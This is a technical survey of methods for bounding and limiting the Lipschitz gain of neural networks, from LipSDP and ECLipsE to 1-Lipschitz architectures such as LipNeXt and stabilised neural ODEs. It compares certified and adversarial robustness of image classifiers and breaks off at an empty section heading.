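Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, where φ applies the activation to each neuron. LipSDP gives each hidden neuron a non-negative number tᵢ, called a multiplier, and collects these numbers in a diagonal matrix T. It then looks for multipliers and a number ρ such that the matrix

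| | |
|---|---|
| −ρI | W₀ᵀT |
| TW₀ | W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T |

has no positive eigenvalues. If they exist, the gain of the network is at most √ρ.

To see why, let the input change by Δx and the hidden activations by Δz, and write Δv = W₀Δx. Multiplying the matrix from both sides by the vector (Δx, Δz) gives

‖W₁Δz‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ tᵢ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ 0

The slope inequality makes every term of the sum non-negative, and W₁Δz is the change in the output. The squared output change is therefore at most ρ‖Δx‖².

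Both ρ and the multipliers enter the matrix linearly, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem whose global minimum standard solvers can find. The resulting bound is never worse than the product of the norms, because setting every multiplier to ‖W₁‖² satisfies the condition with ρ = ‖W₀‖²‖W₁‖². For a deeper network, the matrix has one block for the input and one for each hidden layer, and only neighbouring blocks are coupled.

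### A network with gain 0

Suppose a network has one input, no biases, and two ReLU neurons with input weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, −1). Both neurons compute the same number and the output layer subtracts one from the other, so the output is always 0 and the true gain is 0. Each weight vector has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2.

With both multipliers and ρ equal to 1, the LipSDP matrix is

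| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |

Its eigenvalues are −3, 0 and 0, so LipSDP certifies a gain of 1. No other choice of multipliers gives a lower bound.

The remaining looseness comes from treating the slopes of the two neurons as independent. The output changes by (s₁ − s₂)Δx, which can be as large as Δx if s₁ and s₂ can be any numbers between 0 and 1. In the actual network, the neurons receive the same input, so s₁ equals s₂, but the inequalities do not include this constraint.

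The matrix does not contain the biases either, so a LipSDP bound holds for every choice of biases. If the second neuron has a bias of 1, the network computes relu(x) − relu(x + 1). This function falls with slope −1 between x = −1 and x = 0, and its true gain is 1. No method that ignores the biases can therefore certify a bound below 1 for these weights.

### The error in the most expressive variant

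Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, and LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons to exploit their shared activation function. It was supposed to be the most accurate variant, and it addresses the kind of dependence that is lost in the example above.

LipSDP-Network does not give a valid upper bound on the gain, because the lemma used to justify its terms that couple pairs of neurons is false. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) constructed a network that approximates a cosine and so has a gain of about 1, yet LipSDP-Network certifies an arbitrarily small gain for it.

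The certificate fails in the same way for the two-neuron network. With a multiplier of ½ on the pair, LipSDP-Network certifies a gain of 0. That is correct without biases, but the certificate is supposed to hold for all biases, and with biases of 0 and 1 the gain is 1. The pair term relies on equal changes in two neurons' inputs producing equal changes in their outputs. But if one ReLU neuron's input rises from −1 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1, the first output stays at 0 while the second rises by 1.

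LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer use only the inequality for single neurons and remain valid. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restricts the multipliers to a diagonal matrix for this reason. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still cites the original lemma for the set of allowed multipliers.

### How tight the 2019 bounds were

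On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller upper bounds on the gain than the two earlier methods that Fazlyab and colleagues compared it with. They also concluded that their bounds nearly equal the true gain. This conclusion relies on a supposed lower bound, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices.

The norm of the multiplied weight matrices is not a lower bound on the gain of a ReLU network. The network relu(x) − relu(−x) computes x and has a gain of 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2, and LipSDP-Neuron also certifies a bound of 2. The comparison does support the claim that LipSDP comes close to the best bound that holds for all biases, because large enough biases switch on every neuron over some region, and there the gain equals the norm of the multiplied matrices.

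Running time was the main obstacle. For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and just over 12 minutes with 3,000. To handle deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split them into five-layer pieces, bounded the gain of each piece and multiplied the results. This took about 12 minutes for 500 layers of 100 neurons, but the bound can be looser because the method doesn't analyse layers on opposite sides of a split together.

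### Faster successors

*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces the large matrix condition with an equivalent collection of smaller ones. The method can also add couplings between neurons to tighten the bound. According to *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), only the version without these couplings is valid, because of the error in the original lemma.

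ECLipsE goes through the network one layer at a time. Since each block of the LipSDP matrix interacts only with its neighbours, the large condition is equivalent, for given multipliers, to a sequence of conditions on matrices no larger than a layer is wide. After each layer, one such matrix contains all the information about the layers so far that the remaining conditions depend on. But ECLipsE must choose each layer's multipliers without using weights beyond the next layer, which can make the final bound slightly higher than LipSDP's.

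A second version, ECLipsE-Fast, ignores the next layer as well. It computes a single multiplier per layer from a formula, so it doesn't need to solve an optimization problem. On the two-neuron network, ECLipsE certifies a gain of 1 and ECLipsE-Fast a gain of √2. In general, ECLipsE-Fast improves on the product of the norms by at most a factor of √2 per hidden layer.

For n hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that the computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. They ran all three on a laptop, on ReLU networks with random weights. The table gives each bound as a fraction of the product of the norms, with the running time:

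| Network | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers of 80 neurons | 0.765 (303 s) | 0.765 (28 s) | 0.881 (0.05 s) |
| 50 layers of 20 neurons | 0.379 (83 s) | 0.382 (17 s) | 0.621 (0.006 s) |
| 100 layers of 80 neurons | no result | 0.557 (157 s) | 0.751 (0.14 s) |
| 50 layers of 200 neurons | 0.785 (1,378 s, in pieces) | 0.773 (1,387 s) | 0.884 (0.6 s) |
| 50 layers of 1,000 neurons | no result | no result | 0.912 (15.6 s) |

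For deep, narrow networks, ECLipsE nearly matches LipSDP's bound in a fraction of the time. It is still slow on wide networks, and exceeded the 30-minute limit at 50 layers of 300 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast handled the largest network in these tests, but its bound there was only 9% below the product of the norms, which is much easier to compute.

We also cannot tell from a bound's ratio to the product of the norms how close it is to the true gain, and for these random networks the gap is probably enormous. A large square matrix with random Gaussian entries stretches a typical vector by about half the matrix's norm. The largest network has 48 such matrices in a row, so the product of the norms should overestimate the growth of a typical input change by a factor of around 2⁴⁸, or 3 × 10¹⁴, even before the ReLUs block part of the change. This is a rough estimate, but a bound of 0.912 times the product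 can hardly be near the true gain. Trained weights are not random in this way. On three-layer MNIST networks with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, Xu and Sivaranjani found that all the semidefinite methods gave similar bounds, which again favours the fastest one.

The results for one of their baselines, an earlier method by Combettes and Pesquet called CPLip, look wrong. CPLip appears to give the tightest bounds on small networks, but Fazlyab and colleagues had found it looser than LipSDP-Neuron. Its values in the 2024 tables are almost exactly half those of LipSDP-Layer on every network where both finished. A missing factor of 2 would explain this better than CPLip being the tighter method.

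These methods have since returned to control theory. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses LipSDP and its faster variants to derive stability conditions for feedback loops that contain a neural network, and notes that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP still scale much less well to large networks than the product of the norms. ECLipsE applies directly only to fully connected networks. A convolution must first be written as one large matrix, and Xu and Sivaranjani left residual networks to future work.

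### Global and local gain

All the bounds so far are global, meaning they cover every pair of inputs, including inputs unlike real data. A local gain covers only pairs within a given region, usually a ball around one input. The network relu(x) − relu(x + 1) has a global gain of 1 because its slope is −1 for x between −1 and 0. For x between 1 and 3, both neurons are active and the output is always −1, so the local gain there is 0.

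Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) adapted their method to this case in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. Given a ball around an input, the algorithm bounds the gain from the network's input to each neuron in the first layer. Multiplying this bound by the ball's radius gives a range for the neuron's input. If the range excludes 0, a ReLU neuron's slope is either 1 throughout the ball or 0 throughout the ball. The algorithm uses these narrower slope intervals to bound the gain to the next layer, and continues in this way to the output. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrowing an interval never raises the best bound obtainable from the matrix condition.

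In the example, when x is within a distance of 1 from x = 2, the first neuron's input lies between 1 and 3 and the second neuron's between 2 and 4. Both inputs are positive, so both slopes equal 1, the contributions cancel, and the certified local gain is 0. This calculation requires the biases because they determine which neurons are on.

Xu and Sivaranjani report that, as the ball shrinks, their bound approaches the norm of the network's Jacobian at its centre. This is expected for a ReLU network, because almost every input has a ball around it so small that no neuron switches on or off inside it. The network is affine in that ball, so its gain there is the norm of its Jacobian. However, *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) points out that methods which propagate bounds through the layers become uninformative on large regions. In ECLipsE-Gen-Local, if the gain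 bound times the radius is large, nearly every neuron's range includes 0, and the slope intervals return to the full range from 0 to 1.

Running time matters more for local bounds, because each image needs its own. If a local bound takes as long to compute as the global one, bounding 10,000 test images for a network of 20 layers of 80 neurons would take more than three days with ECLipsE and less than ten minutes with ECLipsE-Fast.

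### Correct bounds that certify no image

Fazlyab and colleagues use the sharper form of the margin certificate, which requires a margin of at least √2·L·ε for perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to ε. With a bound of L = 100 and ε = 0.1, an image needs a margin of about 14.1. If the largest margin in the test set is 12, the certified accuracy is zero, even though the bound is correct and the network may well withstand every attack within that radius.

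The required margin falls only in proportion to the bound on the gain. Lowering the bound to 0.765 of its value, as LipSDP did for the random network with 20 layers, would reduce the required margin to 10.8 and certify the few images with margins between 10.8 and 12. Lowering it to 0.912 of its value, as for the largest network, would reduce the required margin to 12.9, and certified accuracy would still be zero. Even the exact global gain can be far larger than the sensitivity at most inputs, as it was for the cubic equation.

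Training can affect the bound on a network's gain more than the choice of estimation method does. Fazlyab and colleagues found much lower bounds for MNIST classifiers trained to resist perturbations, and obtained useful certified radii from them. Training for more robustness lowered the bound further but also reduced accuracy. A network can also be designed so that its gain is at most 1 whatever its weights, in which case the certified radii depend only on the classification margins.

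## Building networks whose layers cannot enlarge a perturbation

One way to design a network with a gain of at most 1 is to start from a differential equation whose flow is non-expansive and turn it into layers that keep this property. Ehrhardt and colleagues use the equation

dx/dt = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b)

Here A is a weight matrix, b is a bias vector, and σ is an activation function that never decreases and has a slope of at most 1, such as the ReLU. This equation uses A twice, whereas an ordinary residual layer z + Bσ(Az + b) has two independent matrices.

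The right-hand side is the negative gradient of a convex potential. For the ReLU, the potential is half the sum of the squares of the positive entries of Ax + b. The state always moves downhill on it, and because the potential is convex, two trajectories never move apart. To check this directly, let two states differ by Δx. Write Δv = AΔx for the change in the neurons' inputs and Δz for the change in their outputs. The squared distance between the states then changes at the rate

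−2⟨AᵀΔz, Δx⟩ = −2⟨Δz, Δv⟩ = −2 Σ sᵢΔvᵢ²

where each slope sᵢ lies between 0 and 1, as in LipSDP. The rate is never positive, so the flow is non-expansive.

The flow doesn't have to be contracting. With the ReLU, every state at which all neurons are off is an equilibrium, so nearby states of this kind stay the same distance apart. This is an advantage for a classifier, because the flow doesn't have to pull all inputs towards a single point.

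### How long an Euler step may be

An Euler step of length h turns the equation into the layer

x → x − hAᵀσ(Ax + b)

After this step, the squared distance between the two states is

‖Δx‖² − 2h⟨Δz, Δv⟩ + h²‖AᵀΔz‖²

The slope inequality gives ⟨Δz, Δv⟩ ≥ ‖Δz‖², and ‖AᵀΔz‖ is at most ‖A‖‖Δz‖. The new squared distance is therefore at most

‖Δx‖² − h(2 − h‖A‖²)‖Δz‖²

so the layer is non-expansive if h‖A‖² ≤ 2. Ehrhardt and colleagues prove the same limit for a general convex potential, with the gain of the potential's gradient in place of ‖A‖².

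If A has norm 2, the step h may be at most 0.5. For a single ReLU neuron with A = 2 and no bias, the flow shrinks positive states towards 0 and leaves negative states unchanged, so it never increases the distance between two states. The Euler layer multiplies a positive x by 1 − 4h. At h = 0.5 this factor is −1, so the layer computes −|x|, which has a gain of exactly 1. At h = 1 the factor is −3, and the layer sends the inputs 1 and 2 to −3 and −6. In a stack of ten layers with h = 1 that alternate between A = 2 and A = −2, the difference between two positive inputs grows by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, although each layer approximates a non-expansive flow.

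The limit also has a geometric meaning. A neuron with weight vector a and bias b is active on one side of the hyperplane ⟨a, x⟩ + b = 0 and inactive on the other. The layer leaves states on the inactive side unchanged and moves the others towards the hyperplane. With h = 1/‖a‖² they land on it, and with h = 2/‖a‖² they land on their mirror images, so the layer folds the space along the hyperplane like a sheet of paper. Folding cannot increase the distance between two states, but a longer step carries states past their mirror images and stretches the space.

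The norm of A changes during training, so the step size must change with it. Ehrhardt and colleagues fix the total time T of each block and update their estimate of ‖A‖ by power iteration after every training step. They then divide T into the smallest number of equal steps that are each no longer than the limit, 2/‖A‖². For T = 1, a norm of 2 requires two steps and a norm of 10 requires fifty. The convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier and colleagues instead takes a single step of the maximum length.

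Both methods depend on an accurate estimate of the norm. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with bounded gain, points out that power iteration approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. If a convex potential layer has norm 2 but the estimate is 1.9, which is 5% too low, the step is 0.554 and the layer's gain can reach 1.22 instead of staying at or below 1. Gram iteration avoids this problem by approaching the norm from above.

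### The test on Fashion MNIST

Ehrhardt and colleagues compared a convolutional network of these layers with an ordinary ResNet. They trained both for 30 epochs on 30,000 unperturbed Fashion MNIST images. Both were about 88% to 89% accurate on 1,000 test images. The non-expansive network was more accurate than the ResNet under the ℓ2 PGD attack at eight radii below 1.

The experiment is a teaching example that takes minutes to run, and it supports only a modest conclusion. Ehrhardt and colleagues used one attack, plotted the robust accuracies without listing their values, and gave no certified accuracy. They expect a non-expansive network to lose more clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) on harder data sets.

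*Dynamical systems-based neural networks with increased robustness* (Murari and Sherry) reports similar improvements on CIFAR-10. Its networks use contracting layers to compensate for layers that expand, which makes them more expressive while keeping a similar improvement in robustness. This is possible because a layer with gain 2 and a following layer with gain 0.5 together have a gain of at most 1.

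### Orthogonal layers and layers from matrix inequalities

Researchers usually call a map with a gain of at most 1 "1-Lipschitz". The simplest way to make a linear layer 1-Lipschitz is to divide its weight matrix by its norm, but this can shrink almost all differences between inputs. After the division, a large random matrix halves a typical difference, so twenty such layers shrink it by a factor of about a million and the margins almost disappear. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors in particular directions, and small ones also weaken the gradients during training. *LipSSD* (2026), which builds a 1-Lipschitz object detector, therefore keeps all the singular values close to 1.

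A square orthogonal matrix has only singular values of 1 and preserves every distance. Brau and colleagues group the methods for learning such matrices by where the constraint enters:

- A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² in the loss pulls each weight matrix W towards orthogonality, but training usually stops short of it.
- A parameterization computes W from an unconstrained matrix θ. The Cayley transform, for example, forms S = θ − θᵀ and returns (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹, which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, if the off-diagonal entries of S are a and −a, the result is a rotation by an angle of 2 arctan a.
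- A modified optimizer moves along the set of orthogonal matrices, so W never leaves it.

Some layers come directly from the matrix inequalities behind LipSDP. The convex potential layer uses the same step size for every neuron, but the proof also works with separate ones. Let T be a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The layer

x → x − 2AᵀT⁻¹σ(Ax + b)

is 1-Lipschitz if T − AAᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. Setting every diagonal entry of T to ‖A‖² gives the convex potential layer. The SLL layer of Araujo and colleagues, in its simplest form, sets each entry to the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of AAᵀ. This choice always satisfies the condition and needs no estimate of the norm.

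The difference matters when neurons have weights of very different sizes. Suppose one neuron has weights (2, 0) and another has weights (0, 0.2). The convex potential layer must use h = 0.5 for both, so the second neuron changes its coordinate by only 2%. SLL gives each neuron the longest step its own weights allow, so both fold the space completely.

Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer applies the LipSDP condition to a whole network. It places the activation function between two matrices that a single Cayley transform produces.

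### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the highest certified accuracies for networks of this kind at most of the radii they tested. LipNeXt's main predecessors are LiResNet and BRONet. LiResNet estimates the gains of its blocks by power iteration and penalizes their product. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet, which builds orthogonal layers from reflections, and claimed the best clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

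LipNeXt uses shifts instead of learned convolutions. Each block multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some channels by one pixel, and multiplies by the transpose of the same matrix. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation function that takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. Hu and colleagues chose shifts because they prove that a single-channel convolution on an image that wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

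The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, as Hu and colleagues report them. The radii are ℓ2 distances of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. An AOL layer rescales the columns of its weight matrix to keep the matrix's norm at or below 1. "Generated images" means the training set also included synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
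|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| Convex potential layers | no | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| SLL | no | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| AOL | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet layers | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
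| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The largest LipNeXt has more than seven times as many weights as the network with BRONet's layers. Its clean accuracy is much higher, but its certified accuracy at the two larger radii is just over one point higher.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1:

| Network | Generated images | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
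|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

LipNeXt's reported improvement over earlier work at the smaller radius is about 3 points, measured against a BRONet trained without generated images. When trained with generated images, BRONet comes within 0.5 points of LipNeXt with less than a twentieth of the weights. At radius 1 the reported improvement is larger, but the comparison is with a LiResNet that has only 51 million weights.

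The radius of 1 is customary for randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Brau and colleagues show that smoothing also limits gain. The probability that a noisy copy receives a given class, suitably rescaled, has a gain of at most 1/s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. Smoothing works with any base classifier, but it must estimate the probabilities by sampling, so its certificates hold only with a chosen level of confidence and require many evaluations per image, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network certifies an image in one evaluation.

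All these certificates assume that the computed network has its theoretical gain. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format, approximates its updates with a short series, and restores exact orthogonality once per epoch. A 32-block network has 96 matrix multiplications, three per block. If, for illustration, each matrix had a norm of 1.001, the network's gain could reach 1.10, and the true certified radii would be 9% smaller. Other certifiers have contained serious errors. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable faults in the code of an earlier method, GloRo. In one demonstration, the faulty code certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

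### Comparison with adversarial training

The accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack is considerably higher than the certified accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported that an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 85% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 128/255. LipNeXt's best certified accuracy is 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255. The 29-point gap does not measure a difference in robustness, because an attack gives an upper bound on a network's worst-case accuracy and a certificate gives a lower bound. A strong attack on LipNeXt would show how much of the gap arises because the certificate underestimates its accuracy.

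Most of the competition in adversarial training concerns the ℓ∞ norm. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first for CIFAR-10 in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. The network's robust accuracy is about 74% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. On ImageNet at 4/255, the networks covered by *VanillaBench* (2026) have robust accuracies of 26% to 64% and clean accuracies of 50% to 84%. LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 57% is near the bottom of the latter range.

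An ℓ2 certificate becomes very weak when converted to the ℓ∞ norm, because the radius is divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 1.95/255. To cover 8/255, the ℓ2 radius would have to be 1.74, more than four times the largest radius in the table. On ImageNet, with the usual 224 by 224 pixels, even a radius of 1 covers only changes of less than one grey level per pixel.

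The conversion is weak because an ℓ2 ball that contains every ℓ∞ perturbation of a given size also contains many others, such as large changes to a few pixels. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) states that applying this conversion to randomized smoothing gives state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates.

### Small margins

In a 1-Lipschitz network, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, so an image needs a margin of at least 0.6 to be certified at a radius of 108/255. The largest LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly but certifies only 55.8% at this radius. About 37% of the images are therefore classified correctly but with a margin below 0.6.

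A 1-Lipschitz network with a small margin can withstand larger perturbations than an ordinary network with a large one. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary ResNet on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin is 10.2, yet a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 0.07 reduces it to zero. The 1-Lipschitz network's margin is only 0.34, but this guarantees that no perturbation of ℓ2 norm below 0.24 can change its prediction.

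Training has to enlarge the margins deliberately, and this usually reduces clean accuracy. One common method subtracts an offset from the score of the correct class before computing the loss, so an image has a low loss only if its margin exceeds the offset. Another raises the temperature, a number that divides the scores in the loss. Brau and colleagues note that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. AOL, for example, has the lowest clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 table but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among the networks trained without generated images.

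The two largest LipNeXt networks for ImageNet have the same architecture and the same gain limit, but the one trained for a radius of 1 has a clean accuracy of 41.0%, 16 points below the one trained for a radius of 36/255. The difference must come from the demand for larger margins and the training settings that go with it.

### Whether a gain limit must reduce accuracy

A gain limit reduces accuracy when the right answer is a steep function of the input. Ehrhardt and colleagues trained networks to recover points in the plane from distorted, noisy measurements. Undoing the distortion exactly requires a gain of 4. They tried three gain limits, each three times the previous one, and the training error fell as the limit rose.

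Classification is different because only the ranking of the scores matters. Any two-class classifier keeps the same predictions if its score is replaced with the distance from the input to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The gain of this new score is at most 1, because moving the input by some distance cannot change its distance to the boundary by more than that. A gain limit therefore does not rule out any two-class decision rule. The new score is also the best possible certificate, since its size equals the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction.

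Requiring large certified radii can conflict with accuracy. If two images of different classes are 0.3 apart, no classifier can be correct on both and robust within a radius of 0.2 around each, because the two balls of that radius overlap. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites TRADES, an adversarial training method that makes the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy explicit and lets the user choose how much of the first to exchange for the second.

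The reply is that no such exchange is necessary if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose that every image in class A is at least 2r from every image in class B, and define

f(x) = ½(distance from x to B − distance from x to A)

Each distance has a gain of at most 1, so f does too. f is at least r on images in A and at most −r on images in B. Its sign therefore classifies every image correctly, and no perturbation smaller than r can change that sign. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues made this argument in 2020, after finding that images with different labels in common data sets were further apart than twice the usual attack radius.

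The argument proves that a robust and accurate function exists, but the formula requires knowing every image in both classes. With only a training set, f becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which may misclassify new images. Even if the images in a sample are far apart, unseen images may be closer together.

A second gap is that a given architecture may be unable to represent some 1-Lipschitz functions. Keeping every layer's norm at or below 1 restricts a network more than keeping its overall gain at or below 1. Brau and colleagues cite a result by Anil and colleagues that stacks of ReLU layers with this limit on their norms cannot represent |x| without reducing its slope. The residual layers above can, since one neuron with the largest permitted step computes −|x|. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved more generally that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any single-output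 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. According to Brau and colleagues, it is still unknown whether this holds for functions with several outputs, such as a classifier with ten classes.

The experiments suggest that a shortage of training data explains part of the loss. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images under the same gain limit raised the larger network's clean accuracy to 88.2% and its certified accuracy to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues also cite Prach and Lampert, who found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, further gains soon require enormous data sets.

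Networks without a gain limit also lose accuracy when they are trained to be robust. *VanillaBench* compares adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and finds a substantial loss of clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images to reach their 74% robust accuracy, and their scaling law levels off near 90%. They estimate that closing the remaining gap would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for their network.

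## SONet: a provably stable neural ODE whose robustness came from its solver

Layers built from a convex potential are non-expansive because their two weight matrices are tied together and their steps are short. Several researchers have suggested that neural ODEs are robust even without such restrictions. *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) compared neural ODEs with convolutional networks of about the same size. In both, convolutional layers extract features from the image and a final layer classifies them. Between these layers, the neural ODE has a differential equation that runs from time 0 to time 1, and the convolutional network has a residual block.

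The neural ODEs were more accurate than the convolutional networks under every attack. On SVHN images of house numbers, an FGSM attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 left the neural ODE with 30.9% accuracy and the convolutional network with 5.4%. Yan and colleagues measured accuracy only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

### Trajectories that never cross can still separate

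Yan and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that solutions of a differential equation never meet if they start from different states and the right-hand side has a finite gain. In one dimension, a trajectory that starts between two others therefore stays between them, so a small perturbation cannot carry the output past its neighbours' outputs. *Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs* (2022) repeats this argument for medical images.

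But nothing keeps the two neighbours close. Solutions of dx/dt = 10x never cross, yet the distance between any two grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, by time 1. In the cubic equation dx/dt = x − x³, the trajectories from 0.05 and −0.05 also never cross, but they end up near opposite equilibria. In two or more dimensions, a trajectory isn't even confined between its neighbours, because it can go around them.

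Grönwall's inequality, which Yan and colleagues also cite, gives a real bound. If the right-hand side f has gain L, the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most e^(LT) by time T. This bound gives neural ODEs no advantage over residual networks, because for the same f and T = 1, a residual block z + f(z) has a gain of at most 1 + L, which is never larger than e^L. *Ortho-ODE* (2023) makes the bound useful by building f from orthogonal convolutions, which keep L small.

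*Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) offers a different explanation, based on the short steps of a neural ODE, though it notes that the bound is weaker for solvers with adaptive step sizes.

### TisODE

Yan and colleagues then tried to keep neighbouring trajectories together with a modified network, the time-invariant steady neural ODE (TisODE). Its right-hand side depends on the state z but not on time. Training adds a penalty on how far the state would still move between time T, when the network reads its output, and time 2T:

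‖∫ |f(z(t))| dt‖, with the integral running from T to 2T

Suppose a perturbation moves the starting state from z(0) to z(T′), a later point on the same trajectory. The perturbed output is then z(T + T′) instead of z(T). If the penalty is small, these two states are close.

The argument covers only perturbations along the trajectory, a single curve in a space of many dimensions. For the system dx/dt = −5x, dy/dt = 5y with T = 1, the penalty at the starting state (1, 0) is only about 0.0067, but a small change in y grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, by the time of the output.

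The measured improvement was also small. The table gives percent accuracy under PGD for networks trained on clean images and images with random noise. ImgNet10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Data set | ℓ∞ radius | Convolutional network | Neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| SVHN | 5/255 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| ImgNet10 | 5/255 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 14.5 |

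When Yan and colleagues also resized and padded each MNIST image at random, TisODE reached 66.0% at the same radius and the convolutional network reached 55.5%. Random processing is a known source of obfuscated gradients, so these higher figures are weak evidence of robustness.

### The design of SONet

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, set out to build stability into the equation itself. Each block of their Stabilized neural ODE Network (SONet) has two state vectors, x and z, which follow

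dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

Here σ is the activation function, W is the weight matrix and γ is a small damping factor. In the feature-extraction blocks, both x and z start at the block's input, and the output is the final value of z. If v is the combined state (x, z), the equations become dv/dt = σ((A − γI)v), where A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A).

Without the activation function and the damping, this equation would be dv/dt = Av. Because A is skew-symmetric, vᵀAv is zero, so the length of v would stay constant. The equation is linear, so the difference between two trajectories would also keep its length. Adding the damping back would multiply that length by e^(−γt).

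The idea goes back to *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (Haber and Ruthotto, 2017), which used skew-symmetric weights to carry information through very deep networks and added damping because the forward Euler method amplifies undamped rotations. Even with damping, the step must be short. For the linear equation with γ = 0.1 and a rotation rate of 1, an Euler step longer than about 0.2 increases the length of the state.

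Huang and colleagues state their theorem for any strictly increasing activation function, any weights and a small positive γ. They claim that for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that inputs within ε of each other give outputs within δ, however long the equation runs. Even if true, this would not certify any image as robust, because the theorem gives no value for ε.

### Results under PGD

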